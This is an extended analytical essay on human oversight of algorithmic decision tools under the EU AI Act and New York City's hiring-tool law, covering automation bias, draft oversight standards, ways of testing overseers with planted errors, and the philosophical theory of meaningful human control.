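Article 14 binds the provider, and Article 26 binds the deployer. If the benefits official approves a run of wrong refusals, the agency can complain that the provider placed the tax records three screens deep in the software. The provider can reply that it assumed ten minutes per file in its instructions and the agency allowed 29 seconds. Both may be right, and a regulator would have to prove a separate breach against each.

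This division matches the causes of automation bias poorly. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but research has linked the bias to workload, training, the working environment and how far officials answer for their decisions, all of which the deployer controls. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers have a matching duty, because they read the "necessary competence, training and authority" in Article 26 in light of Article 14. That reading is sensible, but a deployer could contest it because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

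Another problem, according to Corrêa and colleagues, is that the provider must choose the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, when it knows little about where people will use it. The benefits tool's provider might not know, for instance, that half of one agency's applicants are seasonal workers with irregular payslips. The Act does not oblige the provider and the agency to work out the measures together. Article 72 does require providers to monitor their systems after sale, so they can learn from deployers which measures fail, but by then the tool has already affected people. Corrêa and colleagues recommend that providers and deployers talk before the first use.

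Putting every duty on one organisation also causes problems, because that organisation may be unable to carry them all out. New York City's law on automated hiring tools binds only employers and employment agencies. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of that law, most employers that use such tools lease them from vendors. Typically, neither the employer nor its auditor has enough access to the vendor's software and training data for a proper audit.

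### Proving that someone was aware

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law expressly mentioned a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a notice requirement and just put a paragraph in the manual. They reject the argument a provider could make that it only has to make awareness possible and is not responsible for what the official thinks. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that requirement would mean nothing if nobody assessed whether the warning worked.

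Their reading makes the duty more useful but harder to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Courts infer other states of mind, such as criminal intent, from outward evidence, and the natural evidence here would be that the official showed automation bias. But a single wrong approval proves little, since careful people make mistakes too. Psychologists usually need many decisions, often made under experimental conditions, to establish a bias. Re-enacting an agency's work as an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine what the officials had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

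In the benefits agency, time stamps 29 seconds apart would mainly be strong evidence of an impossible caseload. They would not help identify an official who spent ten minutes on each file and still deferred too readily to the tool.

Proof of awareness might not be worth much anyway. The physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately after wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for addressing only awareness when other measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce the bias without making people more aware of it. They propose that the technical standard on oversight refer to the current state of research, possibly through a checklist that psychologists have verified, so that the duty develops with the science. However, a small software company would then have to keep up with research in which some professionals defer to their tools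 and others, like the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, mostly ignore them.

### When a human takes the tool outside the law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives organisations a reason to exaggerate a person's part in a decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An employer using a covered hiring tool must commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the report and notify applicants. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and CV 30% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 30% for the score and 40% for the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, even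 though its biases are the same.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023, as job applicants might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may have used no hiring tool and others may have notified applicants by email or post. The researchers coined the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The study also doesn't show how many of the 23 relied on human involvement to stay outside the law's scope, and its sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates. It is still evidence against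 the scope test, because the law gives employers near-total discretion over whether it covers them and gives outsiders no formal way to challenge their decision.

The published audits are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only nine of the 386 ratios fell below 0.8, the level at which US regulators start to suspect discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

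Enforcement did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's work between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city found one problem among 32 companies where the state's auditors found at least 17, and it received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a vendor's site. Few applicants will complain about a tool if they don't know it exists. The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

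DCI Consulting reports that the city agency accepted most of the audit's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would catch employers that misdescribe their hiring process, but not those that truthfully give the score slightly less weight than the interview.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) take the opposite approach for the AI Act. They classify a system mainly by its intended purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the draft, human involvement cannot change that purpose and so has no effect on high-risk status. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that come with the status. The text is a consultation draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice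 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act does have a smaller exemption that depends on human review. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed fields from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk. Point (c) covers tools that look for patterns in decisions people have already made and are not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a tool meant only to support them. The Act does not define proper review, and the provider assesses its own system without prior approval from an authority. Article 14, including its provision on automation bias, does not apply to a system that qualifies. The benefits tool probably would not qualify, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

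### Do oversight laws make bad tools acceptable?

Green, who also ran the pretrial and lending experiments with Chen, doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can advertise an algorithm's accuracy and, when critics object, point to the human who makes the final decision. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its profiling algorithm as objective and precise, but also defended it as a mere "second opinion".

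Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The objection is strong against the court's reason for upholding this sentence, but weaker against the general idea that a score may inform a judge, since a score could tip a close case and still leave the judge to weigh everything else.

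Green also argues that successful oversight could make matters worse. If a tool is unjust even when accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, an overseer who corrects its errors makes the tool harder to oppose.

He proposes that agencies justify a tool before they use it for high-stakes decisions. They would first have to show that the use does not cross a red line, meaning that it is not one the law should ban outright. The tool's role would then depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

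| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the tool's help only where research shows a benefit |

A well-tested benefits tool could compare an applicant's declared income with a tax record almost without human involvement, because the task requires little discretion. An official would still decide whether illness excuses a missed interview, since that requires much more judgment.

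Wherever people and the tool work together, the agency would have to test them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would go ahead only if the tests suggested that the tool improves decisions and that people can do the oversight expected of them. It would also need a plan for monitoring the people and the tool after launch. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's written case and decide whether to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

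Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than the definition used so far, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. His criticism does not cover managers who suspend a tool after studying a year of results, and their work resembles the monitoring he recommends. His evidence also predates the screening trials in which doctors with AI support found more cancers. But those trials do not undermine his proposal, because he wants agencies to produce that sort of evidence before they start.

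The proposal also has weaknesses. A city council with forty technical reports to approve in one evening would face much the same problem as the benefits official, and could approve them all without scrutiny. The proposal also places the burden of proof only on the new tool. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that a human had reviewed were wrong, and no one had required the reviewers to show beforehand that they were reliable. Green responds to part of this criticism that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways.

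### Building distrust into the institution

Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but wants to design oversight to account for overseers' failings. He agrees that agencies should back their oversight with tests where there are workable benchmarks, such as for deaths and injuries. For fairness, where people disagree about what a good outcome is, he warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty.

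His own proposal borrows from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that people in office may be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens can trust a government more because of these precautions. Laux derives six principles for oversight:

- **Justification.** The agency shows that its overseers are competent, if possible by testing them.
- **Periodical mandates.** External auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
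- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, which limits the harm one biased or corrupt person can do.
- **Limited powers.** Oversight bodies check one another, and none has a monopoly.
- **Accountability.** People affected by a decision can appeal it or go to court.
- **Transparency.** The agency publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform.

The principles can conflict. Rotation removes auditors just as they come to understand a system, and groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. Laux also points out that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. The Act should therefore have required a third person to check biometric matches if its two-person check was meant to improve judgement.

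Laux presents no data on whether agencies that follow these principles catch more errors, and "justify" and "transparent" are open to interpretation too. In practice, though, the principles would give a regulator more to inspect than one official's thinking. The regulator could check how many applicants won their appeals, how long an auditor had served the same client and what the agency had published about its officials' performance.

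### Leaving the standard open

The strongest argument for a vague law is that it has to cover a wide range of systems. Article 14 applies to hospital scanners, benefits tools and facial recognition cameras. A minimum review time that suited one would make no sense for another. Laux thinks general requirements may be the most that is currently possible for such a broad law, written before any standard for effective oversight existed. Technical standards and court rulings can add the detail later.

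The Court of Justice has already begun to do this for older laws. Its SCHUFA ruling widened what counts as an automated decision. Corrêa and colleagues also cite an earlier ruling on automated checks of airline passengers' data, C-817/19, in which the Court required member states to give the staff who review individual cases "clear and precise rules". The Court dealt with a vague requirement by asking for rules written closer to the work, where people know what a reviewer sees.

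Filling in a standard through court rulings takes years. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the SCHUFA ruling came in December 2023. Even then, the ruling didn't settle how strongly a company must draw on a score before the score itself counts as an automated decision. If a first major ruling on Article 14 took as long after December 2027, it would arrive in 2033. Courts also rule only on disputes that someone brings, and an applicant who doesn't know how the agency reached its decision has little reason to sue.

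Legislators could require evidence of how well oversight works without specifying the level it must reach. Laux recommends that technical standards require disclosure of how overseers perform. For example, a law could require an agency to measure and publish how many wrongful refusals its officials catch, even if the law cannot specify how many they must catch. Agencies could game this rule too, for example by testing officials only on obvious errors, so someone other than the agency would need to design the test.

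## How could anyone test whether oversight works?

In the EU, a standards committee will probably be the first to define such a test, because the AI Act leaves the meaning of "effectively" largely to technical standards.

### What a harmonised standard does

A *harmonised standard* is a technical specification, written at the Commission's request, that sets out how a company can meet a legal requirement. The standards for AI are the responsibility of JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.

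A finished standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. If the provider of the benefits tool follows a recognised oversight standard and a regulator believes officials still can't spot bad refusals, the regulator would have to prove that the design falls short. A provider may ignore the standard, but would then have to show in its own way that officials can oversee the tool effectively.

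*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu) limits the presumption to the requirements that a standard covers. The presumption applies to the Act's requirements for the system, such as Article 14, and not to the deployer's duties under Article 26. An agency that gives one official 1,000 applications a day therefore can't defend its staffing by pointing to its supplier's compliance.

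### The draft European standard on oversight

The draft is called prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency still expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight (AESIA, 2025), but oversight now has its own document. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. DIN sells the full text from €105.20 and provides the table of contents for free (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The headings show which topics the draft covers but not what it requires.

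The risk management part of the DIN contents list includes the heading "Reaction timeframe", presumably the time within which someone must act to prevent harm. An official might have several hours before a refusal letter goes out, while a worker beside a factory robot might have less than a second. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently accept that nobody can step in fast enough with some systems. What a provider must do instead is not clear from the headings.

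The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the benefits agency, these could mean reading a sample of last week's decisions, checking a claim when the software raises a warning, and watching decisions as they come in.

Automation bias has two headings, one on awareness and one on testing. A testing clause goes further than the notice in a manual that some lawyers fear providers will settle for. However, both clauses and the next topic start on page 21, so the testing clause is less than a page long. That leaves little room for a full experimental procedure, though the clause could refer to one elsewhere.

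The draft also has separate requirements for four ways of intervening. In the ordinary sense of the words, they would give the benefits official these powers:

- **Disregard:** decide a claim without using the tool's recommendation.
- **Override:** replace "refuse" with "grant".
- **Reverse:** undo a refusal that has already taken effect, and restore the payment.
- **Safe state:** stop the tool without leaving applicants stranded.

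The separation is useful because software can offer one of these functions without the others. A tool might let the official change a recommendation on screen but not withdraw a letter already sent. These functions are also the easiest part of oversight to test. A tester can reverse a refusal in a trial account and see whether the payment resumes.

For remote biometric identification, the draft has a heading on "reviewer independence mechanisms", under which a standard could address the problem of a second reviewer who simply trusts the first.

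The draft does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC still have to publish a final version, and the Commission has to review it and cite it in the Official Journal. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the public enquiry has a positive result, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. An oversight standard that took this route could come into use with flaws that commenters had already pointed out.

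The quality management standard is a guide to the likely pace. In late October 2025 its public enquiry was due to open within weeks, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the oversight standard also takes about eleven months from the start of its enquiry, it will be cited in summer 2027. Providers of benefits tools would then have only a few months before their duties begin on 2 December.

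Outsiders can see little of this process. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024), but that case concerned existing standards, not drafts. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An earlier complaint had objected that JTC 21 does not publish its agendas and minutes. The Ombudsman called such concerns significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. If a standard ever specified how many wrongful refusals an official may miss, the committee would be deciding how much protection applicants get.

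### Checklists and experiments

Someone will have to check compliance with the final standard, whatever it requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but the benefits official with 29 seconds per application could pass all three checks. The auditor could add questions about maximum shift lengths or specific skills, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding them. Even a long list would cover only the conditions for good oversight, not whether anyone catches errors.

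In an experiment, real overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and make the right corrections. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of officials different explanations of the same recommendation. Such experiments produce direct evidence, but they require staff time and specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. One study may not be enough, and its results may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear whether an agency should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

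Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The rushed official meets every item on the checklist, so nobody would order the experiment. It would be safer to require experiments wherever a missed error can do serious harm, and to test a random sample of the other systems.

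They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. An agency should therefore set its pass mark before the test. If it waits until its officials have caught 70% of the errors, it could claim that 70% was the most anyone could have expected.

An agency could also plant errors in its officials' daily work, or have a second person review a sample of real decisions. The table compares all four methods.

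| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A few hours of an auditor's time | Whether the overseer catches errors at all |
| Experiment | Specialists, staff time and repeated studies | How people work when they aren't in a study |
| Planted errors | Realistic fictional files, and the time officials spend on them | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Second review | A careful second look at every sampled case | Errors that both reviewers overlook |

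### Spain's forced-error mode

The Spanish guideline on human oversight, which AESIA revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding but is more specific than the AI Act about testing. It recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses this mode before launch and in training, and analyses how people respond.

One of AESIA's examples closely resembles the benefits tool. A system that helps award aid to families suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the suggestion as wrong and enter the correct range. In another example, a system suggests an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to catch and correct it.

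This mode tests what people do, unlike a warning in the manual. Requiring the right correction also makes it harder to pass by objecting to everything. But the guideline doesn't set a number of errors or a pass mark, so one agency could test staff with three crude errors and another with sixty subtle ones, and both would be following it.

AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. That is right for real cases, since nobody should give a patient a wrong dose to test whether the doctor is paying attention. But officials in a test environment know it is a test and will probably be more careful than usual. An agency could reduce this problem by adding fictional applicants to the live queue and blocking any letter or payment in their names, so that a missed error would not harm a real person. Airports do something similar when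 software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

The guideline usually recommends that a person approve every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. One official who had to approve 1,000 applications a day would end up rubber-stamping them, which is the failure the forced-error mode is supposed to expose. The guideline also calls for a record of both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, though this record can't show which was right.

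### How many errors are enough?

Suppose the benefits agency wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an official catches at least 95% of the tool's errors. The strictest test allows no misses. If the official really caught only 95% of errors, the chance of catching $n$ in a row would be $0.95^n$. The agency needs enough errors to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

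The official therefore has to catch 59 errors out of 59. If 5% of the tool's outputs are wrong, it takes about 1,180 ordinary cases to produce that many errors. An official who spends ten minutes on each file and reviews 36 files a day would need about 33 working days. Someone else would also have to review all 1,180 outputs carefully to find the wrong ones, which would take just as long. If the agency plants the errors, it knows in advance where they are.

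A test with no misses is hard even for excellent officials, but the agency can allow some misses if it uses more errors:

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Ordinary cases at a 5% error rate | Chance of passing for an official who catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 87% |

Showing that oversight is poor takes far fewer planted errors than showing that it is good. An official who catches only 60% of errors has less than a 1% chance of catching ten out of ten. An agency that can't run the full test could therefore plant ten errors and would very probably find out if its officials were missing 40% or more of all errors. But a perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, only that an official catches at least 74% of errors.

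The agency must also test the official on correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 59 errors. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, an official who catches 95% of its errors reduces the total number of mistakes only if they overrule fewer than 5% of correct outputs, according to the earlier signal-detection calculation. Showing this takes at least 59 correct files with no wrongful overrides, by the same arithmetic as for the errors. The smallest complete test therefore has 118 files and takes more than three working days.

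These figures hold only if all errors are equally hard to spot and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. Catching 59 misread payslips doesn't show that an official would spot a refusal that ignores a doctor's letter. Testing one official on three kinds of error to the same level would take 177 errors, and testing six officials separately on one kind would take 354. The agency could pool the officials' results, but a good average might hide one official who misses many errors.

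### Why not plant more errors?

If half the files in a test are wrong, an official needs to review only 118 files rather than 1,180 to encounter 59 errors. But someone who finds a mistake in every second file will soon become suspicious of all of them. The agency would then be testing officials when they are more alert than on a normal day.

This problem gets worse as the tool improves. If only one output in a thousand is wrong, one official would have to review about 59,000 ordinary cases to encounter 59 errors, which would take roughly seven years. Planting errors is then the only practical test, but even planting one in every twenty files would make errors about fifty times as common as in real work.

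A reasonable compromise is to give each official one fictional file containing an error each day. Each official would then see 59 errors in about three months, for ten minutes' work a day. Errors would still be more frequent than with a very accurate tool, but officials would not know when to expect one. The agency should also add fictional files with correct recommendations, so that officials who spot an invented applicant can't assume the recommendation is wrong. Telling officials the right answer straight after each fictional file would also help them learn, but the final figure would then mix their earlier and later abilities.

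### What cars have that benefits offices lack

Rules for automated driving show how precise an oversight requirement can be. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and control its speed while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally at least ten seconds after the demand.

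The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. The system must also find at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it doesn't find them, it must warn the driver and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issue a transition demand. An engineer can test all of these requirements by timing the system's responses while a driver pretends to be asleep.

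The regulation can be this exact because the system signals when the driver must take over, and the driver only has to manage the handover. The benefits official has to detect errors in a tool that gives no signal when it is wrong, so a takeover time would have no clear starting point.

The car can also usually stop, which has its own risks but is nearly always safer than driving on without a driver. A benefits agency has no equally safe fallback, because someone waiting for a decision may be unable to pay the rent.

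Monitoring is also harder to transfer. Open eyes and a fastened belt are reasonable evidence that a driver can respond, but an official can look at a screen all day and approve everything on it. Software could hold back new refusals when an official approves them faster than anyone could read the files. This would help guard against overload, but an official could defeat it by leaving each file open for longer. Even in cars, checking the driver's eyes and belt shows only that the driver is available, not that someone who was watching a film ten seconds ago understands the traffic well enough to drive.

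Any test also needs correct answers to compare decisions against, and Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. In hiring, the employer also never learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. A tester could plant pairs of applications that are identical except for the candidate's gender, have the tool rank one far below the other, and see whether the recruiter objects. This would clearly measure how well recruiters catch one kind of unfairness, but someone would still have to decide which kinds to test.

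## What does it mean for a person to control a machine?

Planting two applications that differ only in the candidate's gender tests whether changing that one fact would change the outcome. The best-known philosophical theory of human control is also based on whether outcomes would change if the facts, or people's reasons, were different.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the theory to explain what a political demand meant. Campaigners had insisted that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, must stay under "meaningful human control". Many governments and scholars agreed, but nobody had a detailed account of what the phrase meant, so engineers did not know what to build. Both philosophers worked at Delft University of Technology, as did several people who later extended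 or criticised the theory, so the debate is narrower than the number of papers suggests.

### Tracking

The theory builds on an account of responsibility for everyday actions by the philosophers John Fischer and Martin Ravizza. On their account, people are responsible for what they do if their way of deciding can respond to good reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's.

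Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how people decide and act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements for the whole arrangement of people, software and rules.

The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different, the system would act differently. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that someone knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly had actually learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal.

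A system under meaningful human control has to track both facts and reasons. Suppose the benefits agency accepts illness as an excuse for missing an interview. Its tool tracks the facts if adding a doctor's letter to a file changes the recommendation. It tracks the agency's reasons if its recommendations would also change if the agency decided, for good reason, to accept caring for a sick child as an excuse. A tool trained on ten years of past decisions might keep refusing those parents and still score well on any test that treated the past decisions as correct.

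Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities. They suggest having a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but do not say what it should be.

### Tracing

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does.

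A person can be responsible for harm without being in control when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the time of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do. If they skip the check and the system later prevents them from avoiding a collision, they may be responsible. If the engineers or inspectors failed at their jobs, responsibility may trace back to them instead.

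The same person must understand both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because each group has only half of the required understanding. The same could happen at the benefits agency if the software company knew that the tool misreads foreign payslips but the official who signs the refusals did not. The AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer makes it easy for this to happen, although the instructions for use should help to prevent it.

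### A hand on a switch

Baum and Laux distinguish gates from switches by what happens to a decision if the person does nothing. Someone can hold a working switch without meeting the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That person, much like the official with 29 seconds per application, affects what happens but has too little information and too few options to respond to reasons.

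Meaningful control can also exist without anyone standing by to intervene. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane. The car's behavior then reflects the planners' reasons for protecting cyclists, although no planner is watching it.

Control does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon tracks the commander's reasons and that its conduct traces back to the commander, so the attack is under meaningful human control even though it is a crime. Besides requiring such control, the law would therefore still need rules on what people may use a system to do.

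### Proximal and distal reasons

One movement of a machine can respond to many reasons. A car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, and also to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are more complex and usually further from the action in time, such as a plan for the evening, a traffic law or a society's values.

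*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the dual-mode vehicle as its main case. A person can either drive such a car or hand it over to an automated system. The paper describes how the car might slow, merge and yield at the right moments and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. On an icy evening, for instance, it might keep to the speed limit and make no mistake in any single manoeuvre, yet overtake to save four minutes that the driver would gladly have given up.

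Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car tracked the driver's proximal intentions, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But he had handed over the driving, and he also intended to arrive alive. The car could not detect that he was in no position to step in, so it did not slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond to what the driver wants overall. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping now requires a safe stop when the driver does not respond, which is roughly what this car lacked.

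They also sketch a simple algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that pass, respond to the most proximal.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of John, a tired man on his way home whose car reaches an accident. He wants to drive on, but the car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to help. His legal duty to rescue people is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are not recommending such cars, and they note that a different policy could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

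The two rules show that a more distal reason is not necessarily a better one. A benefits official's intention to grant a claim is proximal, while a ministry's target for reducing spending is distal, so software that followed the rules would block the grant. The scale orders reasons from proximal to distal, but someone still has to decide which of them the software should follow. That choice matters even more for AI agents, whose many small actions can each look sensible even when the overall result does not.

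### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately do not specify whose reasons a system should track. The reasons may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, as long as they are human and relevant, and people may disagree about which are relevant.

Veluwenkamp (2022) found that the word "reasons" is also ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone notices it. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

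Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theory owes much of its appeal to accounts of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's. Those accounts explain why an addict with an irresistible craving is not in control. The addict responds to the craving, which is a motivating reason, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If some benefits officials were prejudiced against applicants from one district, a tool that tracked the officials' motivating reasons would reproduce the prejudice.

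His reading is persuasive, but it fits badly with the example of the unlawful attack. A weapon that does not comply with the laws of war does not track the normative reasons against killing civilians, so on his reading it is outside meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it is under such control, which makes sense only if control depends on the commander's actual motives.

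Veluwenkamp also raises the problem that normative reasons may not belong to any particular person. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. On that view, the driver, the designer and the mayor all share the same reason to avoid a crash, so finding that a car tracks that reason would not show which of them is in control.

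He offers defenders of the theory three ways to respond. They could deny that people share reasons in this way, but that means rejecting a large family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, but they would then need a new foundation for the theory. Or they could, as he prefers, use tracking to describe how the system should behave and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

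Baum and colleagues reply that roles give particular people reasons. The head of a research group has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because her institution has a rule requiring it, even if that rule rests on a principle that applies to everyone. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

The reply is less helpful when several people's roles give them the same reason. The benefits official, the official's manager and the software company all have a duty to prevent wrongful refusals, so if the tool avoids wrongful refusals, its behaviour fits the reason all three share. Veluwenkamp's preferred option handles this better, because tracing depends on what each person was in a position to understand.

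### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, questions whether reasons always point to one course of action. Suppose the benefits agency has one investigator free and two urgent files. One may expose a large fraud, and the other would end a long wait for a family with no income. There are good reasons to start with either, and no common scale for weighing them. A tool that always put fraud first and a tool that always put the family first would both be responding to good reasons. Both therefore seem to pass the tracking test, though they treat people very differently.

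Kozlovski argues that such cases are a challenge for tracing as well as tracking. In the example, an official could understand the tool thoroughly and still be unable to explain why it chose one file over the other, because the reasons would have supported either choice.

Defenders could answer that tracking is meant to rule out wrong behaviour, and that any of the remaining options is acceptable. That is fair for a single case, but over thousands of cases an accident of training could put one group of people permanently at the back of the queue. It would be better for the agency to choose a priority and publish it, which would give the tool a definite distal reason to track. The tool would also have to detect ties that nobody foresaw and pass those files to a person.

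### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

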